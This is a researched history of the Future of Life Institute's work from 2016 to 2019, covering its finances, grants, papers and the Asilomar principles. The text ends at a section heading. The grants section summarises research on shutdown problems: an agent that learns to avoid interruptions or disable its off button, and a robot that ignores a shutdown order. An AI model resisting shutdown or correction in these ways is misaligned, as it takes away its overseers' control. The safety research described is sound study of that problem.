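# The Future of Life Institute, 2016 to 2019, through its annual reviews

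## The institute and its annual reviews

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce the risk of catastrophe from powerful technologies. From 2016 to 2019 it focused mostly on artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons. FLI has five founders: Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the institute's president; Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Viktoriya Krakovna, who later joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. FLI's *Our history* dates the founding, and a launch event at MIT, to May 2014. According to the institute's about page, it was first run by volunteers, whom Krakovna coordinated.

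Tegmark explained the founders' motive in a year-end podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team* (2019). The founders love technology and think it has made life better now than in any earlier period, but they also think it is about to give civilization the means to destroy itself. Tegmark saw no prospect of stopping technology. The aim was to win a "wisdom race" by making people's skill at managing technology grow faster than its power.

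Several terms recur in FLI's publications from these years. AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Value alignment, or AI alignment, is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want or value. In the podcast *FLI 2016* (2016), Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, said this is hard because advanced systems will not work from very explicit instructions and so will have to judge what is right. He added that even how to structure that question needs research. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

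### Puerto Rico, the open letter and Musk's gift

FLI became well known through a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on January 2–5, 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a three-hour session on each of four subjects: the economics of AI, how and when people might create human-level AI, whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and law and ethics. The organizers kept the press out and let nobody share a speaker's remarks without permission. The organizing committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The 79 participants also included people such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superintelligent AI from outside the mainstream of the field. In FLI's 2016 podcast, Aguirre recalled that before this meeting the people thinking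 about AI's long-term effects formed tiny communities that hardly talked to one another and had no research funding.

An open letter followed within a week. In CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on January 11. FLI still hosts the text as the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It focuses on the possible benefits of AI, mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming one, and recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." This mild wording probably helped attract signatures. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio all signed, and the letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time a magazine reprinted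 it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It now has 11,251.

Elon Musk had spoken in the session on the intelligence explosion. On January 15 he pledged $10 million to FLI for a worldwide research program. He said he was doing so because leading AI researchers were now calling safety important. The announcement appeared on the robotics site Robohub as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). FLI used the money to launch its first grant round, which funded 37 research teams.

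### What the reviews look like

FLI's *2015 Making a Difference Annual Report* set the pattern for its later annual reviews. It opens with two pages of headline numbers, followed by a letter from Tegmark, an illustrated summary of the year's "major accomplishments", a pie chart of spending, and thanks to donors and volunteers. The *2016*, *2017* and *2018 Making a Difference Annual Reports* keep that order. Each is about twenty pages long, and the 2016 and 2017 reports also list the papers that grant recipients published. FLI wrote the reports itself, partly for its donors.

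The annual reviews sometimes include events from outside the year they cover, so adding them up will count some events twice. FLI listed a conference held in January 2017 among its "greatest accomplishments" of 2016 because it had prepared for it that year, and then led the 2017 report with the same conference. Tegmark's letter in the 2018 report, dated February 2019, praises a meeting held the month before.

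The newsletters and podcasts are less formal. In the 2016 podcast, eight founders and staff members talked about what had excited them that year. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI December 2018 Newsletter* took "existential hope" as its theme. For 2019 the sources are the podcast in which Tegmark spoke of the wisdom race and a newsletter from the following month, Kumar's (2020) *FLI December, 2019 Newsletter*, which listed eight highlights of the year but gave no budget. The podcasts have one advantage over the printed reports, since people speaking for themselves tend to hedge.

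They also show more clearly who did what. In the 2019 podcast, Jared Brown, an adviser on government affairs, and Jessica Cussins Newman, an AI policy specialist, described work that an organization of volunteers and grant reviewers would have struggled to do. That year FLI had sent comments to the European Commission's expert group on AI, a US defense advisory board and the US standards agency NIST, and had met with the White House science office.

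### From mainstream AI safety to AGI

Tegmark's letters show the change of subject most clearly. In the 2016 report, Tegmark was "delighted to have helped the beneficial-AI movement go mainstream", nearly the same phrase as in the 2015 letter. The 2016 letter mentions "future strong artificial intelligence" once but never AGI, and it discusses nuclear weapons at length. Tegmark wanted the movement to extend into the social sciences in the year ahead.

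In the 2017 report, Tegmark treated the mainstreaming of AI safety as complete and credited it to the Puerto Rico conference and the first grants. He turned FLI toward "the topic that remains most controversial – and ultimately most important": what happens if AGI outperforms humans on all cognitive tasks within decades. He added that most AI researchers expected this, but cited no survey. At the end of 2016, Aguirre's impression had been that most people guessed AGI was thirty or fifty years away, which felt "kind of comfortable"; if the answer were eight, "we should be freaking out right now". Tegmark also wrote that FLI's own 2015 open letter was worded "in vague terms", whereas the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of the January 2017 conference, referred openly to superintelligence and existential risk.

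By the 2018 report, the institute was using the label AGI for both its new grant round and its next conference. The tone was also darker than in the 2016 letter, which had looked forward to UN talks on autonomous and nuclear weapons. Tegmark now wrote that a UN effort to limit lethal autonomous weapons had collapsed, along with the Iran nuclear deal and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

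### Activities, outputs and influence

FLI's reviews mix three sorts of statement that need different evidence, and the 2016 report has good examples of each.

An activity is something FLI's people did. The 2016 report lists 36 AI safety events, made up of conferences attended, invitations to speak and events co-organized. Diaries and conference programs could confirm these events, which show only that FLI was busy. FLI described the figure as "an increase of 36 AI safety events from the previous year", but 36 is the total for 2016. The same three categories in the 2015 report add up to 34, so the increase was about two unless almost none of the 2015 events concerned AI safety.

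An output is a product that others can inspect afterward. FLI reported 43 papers by its grant recipients and printed a list of titles, so readers can look them up and judge them. Readers can't tell from the count alone how good the papers are, or whether the researchers would have written them without FLI's money.

FLI's report claimed that its work had influenced others. It said that FLI's 2015 open letters "were cited in the White House AI reports, helping to cement AI safety" as a mainstream research topic. Readers can check the citation, but its effect on the field is a matter of interpretation. FLI made a stronger claim about its letter against autonomous weapons, which it said "contributed to" a UN decision to set up a group of governmental experts on the subject. To support this, FLI would need some sign that the diplomats had the letter in mind, or that the vote would otherwise have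 gone differently, and the report offers neither. Speaking in the podcast that December, Mallah was more careful about the same decision and credited a different document. He thought a report from the engineering association IEEE, to which he had contributed on FLI's behalf, "may have influenced" the UN. Both claims could be true, but FLI's is considerably stronger than Mallah's and has no more evidence behind it.

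### Money and donors

Spending is the only part of the reviews that readers can check directly against an outside document. US nonprofits report their income and spending each year on Form 990, and the news organization ProPublica publishes FLI's figures in *Future Of Life Institute*.

| Year | Spending in FLI's annual report | Spending on Form 990 | Income on Form 990 | Share spent on AI research, per FLI |
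|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.9M | $1,704,686 | $2,107,287 | 89% |
| 2016 | $2.6M | $2,713,185 | $3,291,262 | 84% |
| 2017 | $2M | $1,952,106 | $2,305,931 | 61% |
| 2018 | $3M | $2,991,793 | $2,720,278 | 75% |
| 2019 | – | $1,278,585 | $2,383,219 | – |

The two sets of figures agree well from 2016 on. The 2017 and 2018 figures match after rounding, and the 2016 figure is about $0.1 million low. FLI's statement that donors gave $3.3 million in 2016 is also consistent with the return.

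The exception is 2015, which has a gap of roughly $1.2 million. A likely explanation is the donor-advised fund behind FLI's grants, which the Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed, according to the acknowledgments in the 2015 report. A donor-advised fund is an account at another charity, which pays out grants on the donor's advice, so payments from it would appear on that charity's return and not on FLI's. This arrangement would also explain why Musk's $10 million never appears as a single sum in FLI's recorded income, which totaled $2.1 million in 2015.

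The drop in the research share in 2017 partly reflects the timing of grant payments rather than a change of priorities. FLI's percentages and totals imply that spending on AI research fell from about $2.2 million in 2016 to $1.2 million in 2017, as the first grant round moved into its second installments, then recovered to about $2.25 million in 2018 with the second round. Outreach also grew from 7% of spending in 2016 to 26% in 2017, or from roughly $180,000 to $520,000. FLI spent that money mainly on its website and educational videos.

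FLI attributed its low overhead to an unpaid board, volunteers and "a very small group of full-time employees". Its tax returns show no pay for any of the five directors in any year to 2020. They also show zero for other salaries and wages, which is odd for an organization with full-time employees. The 2017 and 2018 reports list a core team of six. FLI may have paid its employees as contractors or through another body.

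FLI's donor base was narrow. It received 143 donations in 2016, but only eight donors gave $5,000 or more. Musk comes first in the donor acknowledgments of every report. Tallinn, who was also a director, and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, also appear every year. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another nonprofit, first appears in 2017, and individuals such as Matt Wage, Alexander Tamas and Lee Oxman appear repeatedly.

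### A funder's assessment

Only Open Philanthropy, among these donors, has explained its reasoning at length. It added $1,186,000 to the first grant round in 2015 and recommended $100,000 for FLI's general support in 2016. FLI's staff reviewed the write-up before publication, which makes its criticisms more notable.

Open Philanthropy justified the grant largely by the Puerto Rico conference, which its staff had attended and where they saw "a combination of network, ability to execute, and values that impressed us". They thought the conference had led prominent people with no previous interest in AI safety to take it more seriously, and that the call for proposals afterward had drawn more strong applications than expected. They also thought press discussion of AI risk was often poorly informed, and that a news service with well-known advisers on call could improve it.

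Open Philanthropy doubted that FLI's talent for bringing attention and credibility to AI risk would transfer to other causes, which might need something else. FLI's published articles so far did not seem likely to improve press coverage. Open Philanthropy had the strongest doubts about a campaign, with a budget of about $100,000, to persuade universities and cities not to invest in makers of nuclear weapons. The campaign was meant to create stigma that would push decision-makers toward smaller arsenals, but Open Philanthropy guessed that the link between divestment and nuclear policy was weak. It supported the campaign partly as an inexpensive test of whether FLI could work on nuclear policy at all. It also thought FLI would fairly likely have raised most or all of the money elsewhere, so the grant did more to make FLI's funding certain than to make new work possible.

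Open Philanthropy listed questions for follow-up. FLI's 2016 report answers the easy ones, such as whether the nuclear campaign had persuaded any investor to divest (the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did). The report gives only totals of articles and events for the harder ones, which were whether FLI's news coverage was good and whether its researchers had changed the discussions at AI conferences. Open Philanthropy still kept giving. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, puts Open Philanthropy's total support at $1.9 million.

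### FLI's finances after 2019

FLI did all of this on a small budget. Its four tax returns for 2016 to 2019 show $8.9 million in total spending, and it spent $468,809 in 2020. In 2021, a gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin greatly increased its funds. According to ProPublica, FLI received $670.5 million in contributions that year and spent $379 million the next, including about $2 million on salaries.

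FLI now treats part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, and most of that money seems to be held outside its own accounts. An earlier version of FLI's *Finances* page listed $85,000 in 2024 income from individual and new donors, with the endowment covering the rest. The Form 990 for that year lists $21.1 million in contributions but year-end assets of only $6.3 million. Transfers from a related fund would explain the difference. FLI's return shows what passed through its books but, as with the donor-advised fund in 2015, may omit money that it controls or advises on elsewhere.

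The current version, the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, lists spending of $46,192,000 for 2025, about five times the 2016–2019 total. The institute spent $26.7 million of that on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. Policy work now has its own team. In the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), Tegmark and Aguirre claimed to have helped shape the European Union's AI Act.

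FLI also refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. The rule applies to companies, whereas Musk gave in 2015 and 2018 as an individual. FLI's 2017 report listed him among the leaders of AI companies, with OpenAI as one of his affiliations. It is unclear from FLI's wording whether it would accept a personal gift from the leader of an AI company today.

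## What the AI safety grants produced

FLI's two rounds of research grants left more behind for others to inspect than its other work did: named recipients, dollar amounts and papers.

### How FLI chose the projects

Both rounds had two stages. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI had received about 300 applications for the first round by the end of March. Expert reviewers picked roughly the strongest quarter, and FLI invited those applicants to write full proposals by mid-May. A panel met in late June and chose 37 to fund, about half of the finalists.

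The second round worked much the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) called for a summary of 200 to 500 words, then a full proposal of 5 to 15 pages from applicants who passed the first screening. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel ranked them by expected benefit per dollar.

| | First round (2015) | Second round (2018) |
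|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 300 | 181 |
| Money requested | $105M | $47M |
| Grants | 37 | 10 |
| Money awarded, per FLI's annual reports | $7.1M | $2M |
| Success rate by number | 12% | 5.5% |
| Success rate by money | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Applicants in 2018 were less than half as likely to receive a grant as those in 2015. In both rounds, the share of requested money awarded was lower than the share of applicants funded, because the average grant was smaller than the average request. In 2015, the average request was about $350,000 and the average grant was about $181,000.

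That $181,000 is based on the sum of the individual grants. The amounts listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* total $6,704,830, not $7.1 million. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a page on its current website, gives a third figure of $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients, without explanation.

The highest figure is probably the money available. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, to which Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Musk's money also had to be paid out evenly over three years, so any project lasting one or two years would leave some of it unspent. The lowest figure may be what FLI eventually paid, since its yearly installments depended on progress.

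Nick Bostrom's AI policy center at Oxford received $1.5 million, over a fifth of the total. The next largest grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell's work on value alignment at Berkeley, and the smallest was $20,000. Eleven of the 32 ordinary project grants were for $100,000 or less, partly because FLI had told finalists that proposals below that amount stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure on budgets may have led some strong groups to withdraw, and may help explain why deep learning was underrepresented among the winners. Deep learning has since become the basis of the leading AI systems.

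### The turn to AGI

In its call for the second round, FLI narrowed the subject to AGI safety. Many institutions and potential funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but FLI thought that many of them worked on fairly near-term problems with existing kinds of system. Few resources went to AGI safety. Applicants had to address AGI directly or show that their project was a necessary step toward making it safe. FLI expected to spend about 70% of the money on computer science and related technical fields, and the rest on subjects such as economics, law and policy.

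Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed the ten winners. They fall into four rough groups:

- **Learning from people and cooperating with them ($700,000).** Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $250,000 to model human preferences. Peter Stone at Texas studied teamwork between agents that have no agreed plan, Stefano Ermon at Stanford worked on inferring the goals of several agents at once, and Josh Tenenbaum at MIT studied fair cooperation.
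- **Theory of AGI ($574,289).** Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University received $276,000 for a mathematical study of how to control a universal AI. Jose Hernandez-Orallo at Cambridge compared possible forms of AGI and their risks, and James Miller at Smith College wrote a guide to utility functions.
- **Governance ($500,747).** Allan Dafoe, listed under Yale, received $276,000 for a program on AI governance. The Anh Han at Teesside modeled what would make competitors in an AI race keep a safety agreement.
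- **Extending human reasoning ($225,000).** Owain Evans at Oxford studied "factored cognition", which means breaking a hard problem into small pieces that people or machines can solve separately.

Ermon and Evans had also won grants in 2015. The new projects could start in September 2018 and run until August 2021, so FLI's 2018 report lists their titles and grant amounts but no results. Nearly all the research output in the annual reviews comes from the first round.

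### Counting the papers

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* claims 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers". Its list has 42 entries, and seven of them name no peer-reviewed venue: four preprints, a working paper, a technical report, and a paper on ethical decisions listed without a venue or date. Another seven are workshop papers, which usually get a lighter review than papers at a main conference. The other 28 are in journals or in conference or symposium proceedings, and include a two-page article in *Science*. FLI's label was wrong for the list it printed, though preprints can pass review later. The same report also refers to "over 40 academic publications", which is accurate.

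The label is a poor guide to a paper's importance. The working paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, presents an algorithm for estimating how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before anyone has proved it. FLI thought this could "revolutionize" fields such as economics and game theory. FLI made a much smaller claim for a fully reviewed conference paper about Fourier analysis of hash functions, saying that its method of inference could help with formal guarantees of accuracy.

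The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* claims 33 academic papers for the year but lists 43 items. Two of these had already appeared in the 2016 list, five were still under review or in preparation, and one was a magazine article. Removing those eight leaves 35, still two more than claimed, and FLI doesn't explain how it counted. Only 15 of the 37 grant recipients appear in the list. Russell's team accounts for ten items, while Bostrom's center, which had the largest grant, has none.

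FLI doesn't seem to have kept a running total of papers. In Conn's July 2018 announcement, Krakovna said the first round had supported "over 40 papers", although the two annual figures add up to 76.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means using a person's behavior to infer what they want. The usual version assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) under Russell's grant. It instead treats the person and the robot as players in a single game.

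In each state s of the world, the human takes an action aᴴ and the robot an action aᴿ. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the human wants. It never changes, and only the human can see it. The robot begins with a probability for each possible value of θ, and the human knows those probabilities.

An invented example shows why this changes the human's behavior. A woman wants either tea or coffee, and the robot considers both equally likely. She moves first and can either eat a cookie, which earns 1 point, or reach for the tin of the drink she wants, which earns none. The robot then brings her a drink, which earns 10 points if it is the right one and 0 if it isn't. If she eats the cookie, the robot has to guess, and the expected total is 1 + ½ × 10 = 6. If she reaches for the tin, the robot knows what to bring, and the total is 10. She gives up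 the cookie to teach the robot, and the robot gains by paying attention, although the rules don't separately reward teaching or learning.

The paper also proves that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a standard planning problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the full state of the world.

Later papers have developed the idea. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) solves the game using models from cognitive science. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) considers a robot that is wrong about whether the human is teaching. It proves that a teaching human paired with a robot that takes her actions literally does better than an ordinary human paired with a robot that treats every action as a lesson. Wrongly assuming that the human isn't teaching therefore does less harm than wrongly assuming that she is. Dragan co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent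 of the original. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) notes that the original paper concentrates on the human and robot taking turns, and extends the problem to both acting at once.

Ryan Carey raised the main objection in 2017. He argued that the robot may ignore an order to shut down if its starting assumptions are wrong enough, for instance if they give the human's true wishes a probability of zero.

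### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which FLI supported through Bostrom's grant, is about shutting down AI agents that learn. Its example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it gets nothing. This lowers its average reward for working outside to about 0.5. If the robot learns from these interruptions as if they were part of the job, it will stay inside, even though its designers wanted the boxes brought in. A learning agent might also find out how to disable its off button.

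"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behavior. When someone interrupts the agent, it follows a fixed backup policy, such as stopping, with a probability that rises toward 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still tends toward what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward received, γ is a discount on future rewards, and the maximum covers every action available in the next state s′. The formula uses the best next action, so it makes no difference if a person forces the agent to take another one. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses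 the action the agent actually takes next, which lets interruptions distort its estimates, but a simple modification fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong also extend the result to an ideal agent that no computer could run, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

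The proof relies on strong assumptions. The designers must have chosen the right reward. For Q-learning, the world must be finite, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent, and it must keep trying every action forever. The button must also fail sometimes, which is a poor property for an emergency stop, because otherwise the agent might never explore enough. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the failure rate after t steps is 1/log t, so about one press in seven would fail after a thousand steps and one in fourteen after a million.

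Later researchers studied what happens when an outsider changes an agent's actions in any way, and found that some algorithms ignore the changes while others learn to avoid them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), one of the workshop papers, came from MIRI's $250,000 grant. An ordinary optimizer picks the action with the highest expected utility. This is dangerous if its utility function leaves out something people care about, because the highest-scoring action may be extreme. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the things a competent person might do. It ranks these by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1), in proportion to their base probabilities.

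A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of acting from the base distribution. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms that nobody thought to write down. If the base distribution models a person who would cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause one at most once in 100,000. A smaller q raises utility but weakens the guarantee.

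The bound is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens quickly over a series of separate choices. With q = 0.1, three choices can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. The 2016 report calls the method "satisficing", or settling for good enough. This is slightly misleading, because a satisficer may take any action that scores well enough, including the most extreme one, and so has no such bound.

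In 2017 Tom Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and others applied this kind of randomization to agents whose reward signal is corrupted, and found that it can limit the damage under some assumptions.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) judges the first round in more detail than FLI did, but it isn't independent. Open Philanthropy had co-funded the round. Daniel Dewey, who made many of the judgments, had helped FLI run it before joining Open Philanthropy's staff. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had sat on the review panel. FLI's staff also reviewed the assessment before publication. It sorts the projects roughly as follows:

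- Four seemed particularly likely to help the field grow.
- Nine more were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition.
- Six dealt with policy and strategy. Some of these might well have happened anyway, and Open Philanthropy probably wouldn't have wanted to fund them.
- Eight went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to have done similar work regardless.
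- Two went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, which Open Philanthropy later funded directly.

That makes 29 at most, and the assessment doesn't describe the other eight. It also names few projects to avoid harming reputations, so outsiders can't check most of the ratings. Dewey had low confidence in the ratings because nobody at Open Philanthropy had studied the projects in depth.

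Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its $1,186,000, although FLI might have funded some of them by reducing other grants. The estimate is plausible, since that sum divided by eight is about $148,000, almost exactly the average project grant. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei also seems to have affected the selection. He argued for 11 proposals that otherwise looked likely to be rejected at the first stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

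Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. It was surprised that many three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

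The wider effects are harder to trace. A program director at the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, contacted Russell partly because of FLI's 2015 open letter, and Russell argued for including similar language in a call for proposals. This is decent evidence that FLI influenced a much larger funder, but the letter deserves more of the credit than the grants. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link to a US defense research program on explainable AI, but said it had no specific information to support this. It simply repeated FLI's figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers.

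### Would the work have happened anyway?

The difference FLI's money made probably varied a lot between recipients, and paper counts can't measure it. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that FLI's $49,310 and a small grant from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. For a project that small, FLI's money clearly mattered. Ermon's four papers in the 2016 list, on problems such as counting the solutions to logical formulas, look more like work that a conventional science funder would support.

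In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would. It cared more about the competition as a whole, the first formal one in the field, and about not discouraging talented applicants from working on AI safety.

FLI tried to address this problem in its second call. It warned that it would not fund or renew existing research programs recast to fit the theme, which it called "fishing for money". Finalists had to list all their current and pending funding. FLI also said that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a bad candidate for government or corporate money. These rules are sensible, but they work only if reviewers correctly guess what an applicant would do without the grant.

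A better test would compare the winners' later work with that of the roughly 40 finalists who did not receive grants in 2015. Both groups had passed the same first screening, so the comparison would give some idea of what the money added, but FLI's annual reports cover only the winners.

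## The 2017 and 2019 conferences, the Asilomar principles and the AI Alignment Podcast

### Beneficial AI 2017

The winners of FLI's first grants presented their work to one another on January 4 and 5, 2017, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) contains the program. Twenty-five speakers described funded projects, on subjects from learning human values to training safety researchers. A "red-team" panel that included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed what could go wrong with AGI. Another panel discussed whether recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses each improvement to find the next, would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none.

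The main conference ran from January 6 until noon on January 8. It began with economics, especially how to spread the gains from automation without leaving people short of income or purpose. The second day covered human-level AI in the morning and superintelligence in the afternoon, and the last morning covered law and ethics. The guests included all three founders of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Vitalik Buterin, whose gift transformed FLI's finances four years later, is in the group photo. On one panel, Elon Musk and eight others discussed the likely results of human-level AI, and the video had over 300,000 views by the time of FLI's 2017 report.

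FLI gave three attendance figures: about 160 in its 2016 report, 146 in its 2017 report, and over 200 in *FLI December, 2017 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018). On Conn's page, the caption to the group photo and a list of people missing from it total 157 people. Neither includes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Rao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who were both on the program. Adding them gives 159, so "about 160" is probably right. The 146 may leave out FLI's nine local organizers, though that would still leave a gap of four. The source of "over 200" is unclear, since the workshop's speakers are already among the 159.

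### How FLI made the principles

FLI wanted to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the process:

1. The organizers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how people should manage it.
2. They looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles.
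3. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily in response.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft. They added several principles, improved others, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
5. FLI surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles in the final list had the support of at least 90% of them.

Anthony Aguirre said this work began with brainstorming inside FLI in 2016. FLI's account gives no vote counts and doesn't list the principles that failed.

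The 90% threshold is high, but it applied to each principle separately. If exactly 10% of attendees had rejected each one, the average attendee would have rejected 2.3 of the 23. Such a high threshold also favors wording that few people can object to. And because FLI had chosen the attendees, the vote measured agreement only within that group.

### What the principles ask for

The principles come in three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reproduces them in full. Many are broad statements that AI should be safe, respect privacy and benefit as many people as possible, but four need more explanation.

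**Race avoidance** is one of the research principles: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The worry is that a team that spends an extra six months on testing may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Even if all the teams prefer to be careful, they might still rush because none can trust the others to wait. The principle includes no way for competitors to check on one another. Under a separate principle, an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

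**Value alignment** requires designers to build highly autonomous systems whose goals and behavior "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Good behavior so far is not enough to meet this standard. Anca Dragan, a signatory FLI interviewed, said that robots won't revolt but will optimize whatever people tell them to, so people must specify the world they actually want. Francesca Rossi of IBM thought the principle too narrow and wanted it to also cover systems that advise a human who makes the final decision.

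**Capability caution** is the principle that, because there is no consensus among experts, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the wording but was bothered by what he read as its implication, that superhuman AI was an imminent danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case. He argued that if AI turns out weaker than expected, the preparation will have done no harm. That argument does not account for the resources the preparation would take, which were part of Weld's complaint.

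**Recursive self-improvement** calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that could rapidly increase in quality or quantity by improving or copying themselves. Read literally, it covers only systems "designed to" do this, not those that gain the ability unexpectedly.

### Did they have "real teeth"?

In the 2017 report, Max Tegmark wrote that the principles "had real teeth" because they openly mentioned recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk, and leading researchers had signed them anyway. Most of the principles use "should", but three use the slightly firmer "must", and two of those concern catastrophic risks and self-improvement.

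No organization monitored the signatories of the Asilomar principles, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organizers hoped the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals". That December, in the institute's year-end podcast, *Beneficial AI and Existential Hope in 2018* (2017), Aguirre was pleased with the policy ideas coming from FLI and others but conceded that "not that much action has been taken anywhere".

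In the same podcast, Tegmark said it was now impossible to dismiss such concerns as coming from "people who have no clue about AI". Within two years, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI guidelines, dismissed them this way. It attributes the fear of superintelligence mostly to people without technical experience, such as Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates, and adds that "real" experts find the idea of strong AI rather absurd. It cites Ryan Calo, a law professor who had spoken at Asilomar. The signatures of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Hassabis are good evidence against that generalization.

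### Who signed

At the end of 2017, the signatories included over 1,200 AI researchers and 2,500 others, according to Kumar's newsletter. The 2017 report gives the exact number of researchers as 1,273. FLI's 2018 report seems to combine the two groups. It names about a dozen well-known signatories, then refers to "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts".

The total is consistent with the earlier figures, since 1,273 and 2,500 make about 3,770, but the description is not. In January 2017 FLI had invited "researchers and concerned citizens" to sign, so many of the 2,500 may have had no special knowledge of AI. By FLI's own count, about a third of the signatories were AI researchers. FLI also described the principles as endorsed by research leaders "at" DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, which is accurate but could easily lead readers to think the companies had signed.

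The list of signatories kept growing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) reports that the principles had been signed by almost 1,800 AI researchers and almost 4,000 others, whom it describes as leaders in government, industry and academia.

### California's resolution

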